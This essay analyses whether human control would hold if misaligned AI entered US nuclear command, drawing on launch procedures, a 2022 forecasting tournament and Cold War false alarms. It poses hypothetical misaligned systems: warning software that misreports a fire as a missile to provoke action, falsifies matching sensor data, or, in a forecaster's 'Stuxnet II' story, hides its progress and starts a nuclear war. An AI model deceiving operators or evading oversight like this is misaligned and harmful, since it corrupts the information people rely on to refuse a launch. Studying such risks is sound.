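# Whether human control would prevail in a nuclear war involving AI misalignment

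## How a nuclear launch is decided and where AI could enter

Forecasters and security scholars disagree about whether a misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) system, one that pursues goals its developers or operators did not intend, could cause a nuclear war that people would otherwise have prevented. Optimists think this would take a long series of failures, and that people could stop it at any step. Pessimists expect AI to be involved in most major disasters, including nuclear war.

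Both positions depend on how a launch happens. In the United States, whose procedures outsiders know fairly well, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president may consult advisers but needs no one's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

That order travels through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, people, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. NC3 has to make a launch possible whenever the president orders one, even during an attack, because an enemy who could cut the president off from the missiles might think a first strike worth trying. It also has to prevent any launch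 the president has not ordered, whether the cause is an accident, a thief or a rogue officer. These requirements conflict, because each extra lock, code or second key-holder that makes an unauthorised launch harder is also one more thing that can fail when a genuine order comes.

### From the first sensor to the missile crew

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of the US response to a Russian missile attack. About one minute after launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines. The data go immediately to warning teams at the joint US-Canadian aerospace command (NORAD), at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and at the Pentagon's command centre. By the fourth minute, the teams must report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. If confidence is medium or high, officers bring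 the president and whichever advisers they can reach into a conference between the fourth and ninth minutes.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes a less abrupt process for anything short of a massive surprise attack. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that advisers first try to confirm what is happening, and that more senior people join step by step, with the president joining last if needed.

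In Blair's timeline, the head of Strategic Command then has about a minute to brief the president on the threat and the possible responses. Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. American practice is to compare two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because a fault in one kind of sensor should not be enough to confirm an attack. Officials call this "dual phenomenology". But the president is already weighing a response by the time the radars detect the missiles and, as Knight-Boyle notes, could order a launch before then.

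Estimates of how long the president would have to think vary. Blair estimates seven minutes, from the tenth minute to the seventeenth. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at most, after subtracting the time officers need to rule out a false alarm and to launch the missiles. These estimates assume that the incoming missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive from Russian territory. Missiles from submarines near the American coast might take half as long. The estimates give little basis for dismissing the concern of Ronald Reagan, who wondered in his memoirs how anyone could apply reason in six minutes.

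Once the president wants to discuss strike options, the emergency conference becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference". A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries the "football", a briefcase containing secure communications equipment and a menu of prepared strikes. The president picks an option and reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves that the speaker is the president but does not launch any weapons. Blair estimates that the whole exchange takes half a minute. The Pentagon's command centre then converts the choice into an encrypted message of roughly 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, the authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons.

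Crews receive the message around the twentieth minute and check its codes against a sealed set from their safes. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Officers "vote" for launch by turning their keys, and two crews' votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if six of the ten officers refused. The land-based missiles launch between the 22nd and 27th minutes, just before the first Russian warheads land. Submarines begin firing at about the 35th minute. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile in flight.

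The crews check that an order is genuine, but they have no way of judging whether the warning behind it was real. According to Knight-Boyle, the system as a whole guards strongly against accidental or unauthorised launches, but it depends on the judgement of a few people near the top to avoid an authorised launch based on a mistake.

### Why the decision is so hurried

The hurry comes from launch on warning, which means ordering a retaliatory strike once sensors detect an attack, before the warheads land. Missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, and a president who waits may lose them. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history called firing on warning the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. The National Security Archive (2019) published that history, along with records of how the practice entered the main American war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

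Launching on warning remains an option, but no rule obliges a president to do it. Defenders of the present posture, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, point out that the United States has nuclear forces that would survive a first strike, so a president can wait. Some also doubt that a president would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. Critics reply that the menu of strike options, the short time to decide and the vulnerability of the silos all push a president towards firing. Congress was worried enough to ask, in its defence act for 2019, for a study of ways to give the president more time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study of the question by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, begins with the fear of a launch on false warning.

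A false warning, whatever its cause, can do far less harm if a president waits for the first detonation before launching. The damage a corrupted warning system could do therefore depends heavily on whether leaders would actually launch on warning.

Leaders can also decide to use nuclear weapons more slowly. The president may raise the subject first, most plausibly during a crisis or a regional war with another nuclear power. Because no missile is incoming, officers have time to ask questions and summon advisers. A false alarm matters less in this case than what leaders have come to believe over days or weeks about the enemy's plans.

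### Where AI could enter

AI can affect a launch even if humans make the decision. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on US-Russian nuclear arms control, said on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI has to be used throughout nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), but should not make the decision to use the weapons.

AI could most obviously enter at the warning stage. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that could separate missiles from false tracks, compare a heat signature with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. This could make nuclear war less likely. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) argues that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. But recognising a launch is easier than knowing what it means, and Agahi doubts that AI systems will understand the political and military setting. Intelligence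 analysts study that setting, and AI could assist by combining satellite images, radar data and intercepted messages into an estimate of what an adversary is preparing. Such an estimate influences whether officers believe a warning and what a president does about it.

AI could also advise leaders directly, by predicting an enemy's response or ranking the options. Some of this advice may come from systems built for conventional war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's plan to connect its command networks relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and that integrating nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) is one of the plan's five lines of work.

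In communications, software could route, format or check messages. Errors can happen without AI. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. An AI system would need the right codes to forge an order, but it might not need them to delay or garble a message.

Cyber defence is harder to assess because AI can help both attackers and defenders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats AI as both a possible improvement to network security and a potent tool for breaking it. Older NC3 equipment was largely safe from hackers because it was not connected to the internet, but Knight-Boyle expects modernisation to leave NC3 more exposed. An AI system might therefore get into NC3 without any official having put it there.

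An AI system with no nuclear role could also start a crisis that ends in a nuclear decision. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could knock out command centres or nuclear forces very quickly, and that AI-based intelligence could reveal where missiles and submarines are. A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate has a reason to fire early. Warning sensors also cannot detect whether an approaching missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

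### Misalignment and malfunction

A malfunctioning system fails at the task its makers built it for, without pursuing a different aim. For example, software that scores how likely a heat source is to be a missile might give a burning gas pipeline a high score because the two look alike in infrared.

Now suppose that training rewarded the software whenever operators acted on its reports, and that its goal became getting them to act rather than reporting accurately. It correctly identifies the fire but reports a missile because that report gets a response. This is misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as a tendency to use capabilities in ways that conflict with the intentions of both developers and users. The report separately treats systems that someone designs or instructs to undermine human control. By its definition, a hostile state's AI cyberweapon that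 does what its owners want may be dangerous but is not misaligned.

The distinction between malfunction and misalignment matters because existing checks are better at catching malfunctions. A fire that sets off an infrared sensor will not produce a radar track of a missile. Radar would also contradict a misaligned system that could alter only the infrared data, but a system that could alter both streams might make them agree. Inspecting the system beforehand may not reveal the problem either. Fujimoto and Benz recall that arms inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from an identical-looking permitted one by measuring its neutrons, but they know of no comparably objective test that would reveal harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

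### Having a person in the loop, and having control

A human-in-the-loop rule requires a person to make a decision before the system acts on it. The United States has committed to such a rule for nuclear weapons. A president can satisfy it by approving the recommended option after a one-minute briefing.

Effective human control also requires that a person have the information, time and power to refuse or reverse what a machine proposes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. This requires someone who can set and revise the goals, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system also needs enough capacity to handle whatever gets in the way, including enough time to react, and its parts must serve the same ends as the whole. In the tenth minute of an alert, an American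 president has complete power to refuse but depends on others for the sensing and has almost no time left. A misaligned warning system would leave the president's legal authority intact but corrupt the information on which any refusal would have to be based.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can also weaken human control. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that this bias can combine with shorter decision times to reduce deliberation, even when people formally remain in the loop. The bias varies between groups, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less of it at the US Military Academy than among the general public.

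### The five links of the chain

A nuclear exchange is a war in which at least two sides use nuclear weapons against each other. Misaligned AI would cause one only if the war would not have happened without the system's own misaligned behaviour, and for that five conditions must all hold:

1. An AI system operates where it can affect a launch, because people put it there or because it gained access.
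2. The system is misaligned in a way that matters in a crisis.
3. Other sensors and people miss this.
4. Someone with authority orders a launch, or has delegated it, which means giving launch authority in advance to a subordinate or a machine.
5. Nobody stops the weapons from being fired.

In the pipeline example, the scoring software would have to be part of the warning system and misreport the fire during a tense period. The radars would have to give either no reading in time or a false one that matched, and the analysts would have to believe the software's report. The president would then have to choose to launch on warning, and enough crews would have to turn their keys. An accurate radar reading, or a president who decided to wait, would end the sequence.

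The later cases test these links. They cover the 2022 forecasting tournament in which both sides argued their positions, past false alarms, an automated Soviet launch system, the rules on human control, simulated crises, the AI agent incidents of 2026, and the prospect of states going to war over AI.

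## The 2022 forecasting tournament in which both positions were argued

Optimists and pessimists both set out their reasons in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, ran the tournament. It recruited 80 experts in fields including AI and nuclear weapons, and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Among other things, the participants estimated how likely AI and nuclear weapons were to kill a large part of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

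Forecasters last updated their estimates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The estimates therefore show what informed people believed then, but are a poor guide to the odds today. The forecasters' reasons have held up better because many concern how armed forces and governments behave.

### How the tournament worked

The tournament had four stages. Forecasters recorded their own estimates, shared them in teams, tried to change each other's minds and revised their numbers. The published medians come from the final stage. Each team also wrote a "rationale", a summary of its members' arguments for high and low estimates, and the organisers gave prizes for good rationales.

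These rationales are an uneven source. Some forecasters contributed often and others rarely, and the Forecasting Research Institute warns that the rationales leave out influential arguments that nobody wrote down. One superforecaster later complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as when AI would become dangerous. Other participants recalled careless answers, including higher probabilities for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050.

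Forecasts for 2100 are hard to reward, since nobody can check them for decades and nobody can collect a prize after human extinction. The organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and their scores depended on how accurate those predictions were. Someone who believed that AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction could say so without hurting their score, as long as they also predicted that most superforecasters would give a figure below 1%. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that most of the prize money was for persuading others, guessing others' forecasts, or correctly predicting smaller events on the way to extinction, such as a limited nuclear exchange.

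### What the forecasters predicted for 2100

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which in 2022 would have meant about 800 million people. Extinction included any fall in the world's population below 5,000. Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts together with the institute, and the Forecasting Research Institute, in its summary of the nuclear forecasts, give these medians:

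| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their medians implies that, roughly, they expected 1 in 50 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. Forecasters noted that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people on isolated Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra would probably not be targets. Those who worried more about AI imagined changes to the whole planet that even these people could not escape. In one team's example, an AI system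 reduced the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

None of these figures is the probability of a nuclear war caused by misaligned AI. Such a war could count under both headings, and forecasters listed the effect of advanced AI on nuclear risk among the questions they could not resolve. The nuclear figures also leave out nuclear exchanges that kill less than a tenth of humanity. Many forecasters thought that killing that many people would take either a large number of weapons aimed at cities or a severe "nuclear winter", a period of cold caused by smoke from burning cities. The superforecasters gave a 0.5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 but a 4% chance that a single use of a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by then.

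Forecasters also disagreed about what the past implied. Most started from a count of zero nuclear catastrophes, while some started from the one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years (two if Hiroshima and Nagasaki count separately). One team reported that this choice could change an estimate tenfold or more. People with higher forecasts gave more weight to Cold War close calls and to how badly leaders had behaved before them. The disagreement matters for the question of human control because a false alarm that ended peacefully might show that people catch errors, or only that they were lucky.

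Several things make the gap between the experts and the superforecasters hard to interpret. Only 13 nuclear experts and about 30 AI experts answered the questions on their own fields. About 42% of all the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Another noted that in a parallel survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold when the question used odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, though no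 one had tested this.

Reciprocal scoring does not settle which group to believe. In both groups, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts (only five people) put it at 0.24%. If this skill carries over to forecasting the distant future, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, but not at predicting experts.

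The superforecasters estimated that the risk from AI was low, but they did not dismiss it. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers, they gave AI the largest share.

### Why some forecasters expected people to stay in control

The optimists mainly argued that nobody would hand a dangerous weapon to a machine. One forecaster could not imagine people giving AI enough control over anything deadly to cause a catastrophe. Members of another team expected people to recognise the danger in advance and not give AI sole discretion over nuclear weapons. A third team's rationale includes the prediction that "a human will always be kept in the loop to safeguard runaway AI".

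These arguments concern who orders a launch, the fourth link of the chain. They do much less to rule out earlier failures, such as a president believing a false warning. To rule out that case, the optimists would also need to show that other sensors and officers would catch the error.

One forecaster argued that armed forces had no reason to want AI near nuclear weapons, because nuclear warfare has built-in delays that cancel the benefit of a machine's speed, and the machine might misread its sensors. The forecaster was worried about a malfunction, not a system with aims of its own. The argument is fairly convincing for the decision to launch, since a president who has minutes to decide gains nothing from having a machine choose the response in a millisecond. It is less convincing for the assessment and briefing that come before the decision. Software that shortened this work could give the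 president longer to think, which is a good reason for an air force to buy it.

Some optimists also thought that governments would regulate AI once it became risky, or that developers would confine each system to a narrow function, build in fail-safes and use other AI systems as checks. One team argued that an AI system trying to seize supply chains and factories would have to face the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan. This may be reassuring about a war between people and machines, but in the nuclear case the danger is that a misaligned system leads those same armed forces to fire at each other.

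Another team doubted that AI would make much difference to nuclear deterrence. It might make a first strike easier or harder, or have little effect. A participant elsewhere added that people tend to underrate defence when they forecast very uncertain events with no track record.

Together these arguments support the optimists' claim that a nuclear exchange caused by misaligned AI would require a long series of failures. Regulation and built-in fail-safes, if they existed, would also have to fail before all five steps in the chain could occur. Each condition lowers the probability, but by less if one failure makes the next more likely.

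### Why others expected control to fail

Forecasters on the other side thought that militaries would want AI's speed. One team wrote that militaries were already looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, and that this would lead them to use advanced AI in deciding whether to launch. The team expected militaries to do this because they believed AI was less likely than a person to launch by mistake, but it thought the opposite might be true.

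Another forecaster argued that armed forces adopt new technology early, overrate their abilities and often fail to understand what they have adopted. The forecaster thought the danger of AI leading to nuclear war was rising, especially outside the West, where planners might not have learned from films such as *WarGames*. The remark about films is weak evidence about any real general staff. The broader point about overconfidence is more plausible, and it concerns the third link, because officers who do not understand how a system fails would have trouble spotting the failure.

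A third argument, which does not depend on military urgency, was that people would hand over responsibility for efficiency and convenience. One team expected this to continue until AI was making decisions in the systems on which human survival depends. It also expected AI to become part of more "vital command and control systems". Humans could lose control this way without anyone deciding to give it up, because each transfer would look reasonable. A rule against giving AI the final launch decision would not prevent the other transfers.

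The most detailed scenario for nuclear war in the rationales involves a cyberweapon that the team called "Stuxnet II", after the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. A military programme with poor safety rules trains the weapon to take over industrial control systems and start a nuclear war against a hostile government. The weapon passes its tests, learns to hide its progress, and then decides to prove itself in a real attack. It strikes on 1 May, when military parades give it cover.

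The story covers the first two links well, since the weapon gains access without permission and acts on an aim that its operators do not share. But the forecasters do not explain how the weapon gets past the launch crews and their authentication codes, which industrial control software does not hold. To make the story plausible, they would have had to describe either a country whose weapons had weaker locks or a cyberattack that persuaded leaders to give a real launch order.

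One team also gave a reason to expect trouble from AI systems much less capable than a person. It argued that the risk comes from using AI in areas that are already dangerous, such as war, nuclear material and pathogens, and in systems that everyone depends on, such as energy, food, finance and the internet. If AI ends up in all of these, it will be present when almost anything goes badly wrong. This is the best support in the rationales for the pessimists' claim that AI will be involved in most major disasters, but it supports the claim only for AI-linked disasters, in which AI contributes in some way. A further argument about what each system did is needed to show that the disasters would be AI-caused, meaning that they would not have happened without the system's own misaligned behaviour.

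The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants on either side changed their minds, even among the most active, who had money to gain by persuading others. The two groups ended furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease.

### The 2023 attempt to find the source of the disagreement

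One possible explanation was that the participants had not engaged with each other properly. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an "adversarial collaboration", a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 22 people for eight weeks. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

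The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

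Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, after weighting both results by their likelihood.

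The study's main question covered a nuclear war involving AI only if it caused an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. If a misaligned system started a nuclear war that killed two billion people and the survivors rebuilt, the war would have counted as a catastrophe in the 2022 tournament but would not have met the 2023 definition. A sceptic could therefore think such a war quite likely and still answer 0.12%.

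A separate survey about the next thousand years covered more outcomes, including a halving of the population through misalignment and a severe fall in human well-being because of AI. The groups were much closer on this survey, with the sceptics at 30% and the concerned participants at 40%. They differed mainly about timing, since the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100 while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period.

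Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement over this century to four questions: how soon AI will far surpass people in everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The difficulty of killing everyone matters little to whether people could prevent a nuclear war, because such a war could happen without killing everyone. Society's response matters a great deal, since it includes whether governments keep AI out of launch systems and whether officers check the information AI gives them. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly.

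Some of the sceptics still found their own estimates alarming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one calls a 1% risk high, and another thinks policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%.

### How the forecasts of AI progress have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the results with the probabilities that each group had assigned to them in 2022:

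| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May 2026, found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact further over the previous nine months.

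This record counts against the superforecasters' low estimates to the extent that those estimates assumed slow progress, as many did. The rationales had two main topics, one of which was whether advanced AI would arrive in time. Forecasters with low estimates pointed to failed predictions of human-level AI.

The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the tournament does not show that the experts were better forecasters in general. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts made the larger errors on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple extension of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and how high they had put the risks by 2100.

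Another limitation is that the AI questions concerned test scores, which measure what a system can do. They don't measure whether an air force will connect the system to its warning network, whether a radar operator will contradict it, or whether a president will wait for the first detonation. Faster AI progress probably makes the first link of the chain more likely, because more capable systems are more useful to armed forces and better at breaking into networks. It could make the third link more or less likely, since better AI might deceive officers or help them catch an error.

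In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or would transform the world as deeply as if it could. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly, but it suggests that the two groups would still disagree if both expected powerful AI. The experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters' under this assumption, down from about nine times before.

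## False missile warnings that people rejected, and Patriot warnings that crews trusted

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about whether the Cold War's false alarms showed that people catch errors or only that they were lucky. Declassified records show what American officers saw during several of these alarms and why they did not believe it. The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 came from malfunctions or wrong data, not from AI. But the officers had to notice that a warning was wrong before anyone acted on it, and the third link of the chain depends on people doing the same.

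### How often officers had to judge a warning

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three levels of emergency conference call. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the main command posts compare their data. A threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference brings in the president.

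In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about detected objects that might have threatened North America. Only four events reached the threat assessment level, and by October 1980 nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

Two of the four events began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile fired from a submarine. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, joined the call at four in the morning. In a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), he wrote that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing in the defence secretary and the national security adviser, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track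 and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom had meanwhile been wondering how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain.

In March 1980 a radar detected four real missiles, which the Soviet navy had launched from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, one appeared to be heading for the United States. The other two events came from NORAD's computers.

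### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a massive Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as that of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos, so it was not an obvious glitch.

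The pattern was realistic because it came from a simulated attack that NORAD used to test its computers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that test software had somehow sent its data to the live warning display. It calls the newspaper story that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake a distortion, though people still repeat it. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault, and he could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused for lack of funds. It later got a $16 million test centre away from the live system.

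The best record of how officers caught the error is a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded within two weeks in *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds. The infrared satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. Officers could make this comparison because some sensors sent data directly to their command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. A threat assessment conference declared the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

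By then, ten fighters had taken off in response to the alarm, as had the aircraft from which a president would run a nuclear war, though without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. The memo is probably the better source because Brown wrote it soon after the event with access to military reports, although he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

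The best-known part of the story is harder to date. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs what Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates dated the calls to November 1979, and the National Security Archive's 2012 account follows Gates, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

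The timing fits June better. The 1979 alarm began at about 3 a.m. in Colorado (5 a.m. in Washington), according to UPI (2019), and lasted only a few minutes. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time and lasted half an hour. But Gates remembered that an exercise tape had caused the alarm, which fits only 1979. On either date, a false warning came close to reaching the president even though officers at several command posts already doubted it.

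Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter that the mistake had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, took it more seriously, writing that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

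### The faulty chip of 1980

The alarms of May and June 1980 came from a faulty 46-cent electronic component. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the component failed, it randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

On 28 May the error lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes the false alert on 3 June. A screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, then 200. After six minutes it showed 2,020. The Pentagon's screen was blank until the twelfth minute, when it also showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

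NORAD's own screens never showed any of this, because the error arose only in the messages it sent out. NORAD had no display of those messages, so its officers learned what the others were seeing only when someone telephoned.

Officers at every command post decided within minutes that the warning was false. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, put the time at two to three minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers rejected the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different figures.

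Even so, the military response continued for much longer. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, so crews ran to their planes and started the engines within two minutes. The president's emergency aircraft taxied into position for take-off, according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But a conference at that level automatically prepared Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. The plane took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading.

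Three days later, technicians ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and reproduced it. A software fix, installed after the earlier alarm, failed to block the false messages, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the warning, and the bomber alert ended after 17 minutes. GAO lists another threat assessment conference for this alarm, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says that officers kept the response below that level.

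Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators considered starting the engines a sensible precaution, since bombers on the ground are easy targets and an attack would have required many more steps. The records support the senators on retaliation, which no officer is known to have proposed. The records also show that people judged the warning correctly, but that aircraft were already moving under procedures written in advance.

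Such movements could be dangerous if the other side saw them. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own, and a US defence official would not rule it out. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the alarms could have turned out worse during a political crisis, or if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the same time. Officers might then have detected a real launch on their sensors while their screens showed the false numbers.

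Brown worried about the opposite error, that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews could have handled an actual attack that began with stray data. NORAD responded by changing the format of the test messages, checking outgoing warnings against the original data and adding a screen that showed what it was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's report with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

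### Petrov's alarm of September 1983

The best-known Soviet false alarm came at a worse time, in 1983. Soviet records published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior military, intelligence and political figures feared a Western first strike that year, to varying degrees. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had made it a priority not to miss preparations for one.

On the night of 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the shift at a satellite warning centre south of Moscow. The computer reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that the computer had rated the warning's reliability as "highest". Engineers later found that the satellite's software had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

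Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the report. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar did not confirm the launches, though it could not have detected missiles that far away for some minutes. Staff who checked the satellite's visual data could not see a launch either. He also knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. After about five minutes, by the usual account, he reported a malfunction to military headquarters. He later said he had been far from certain, and he knew he was right only when no missiles landed.

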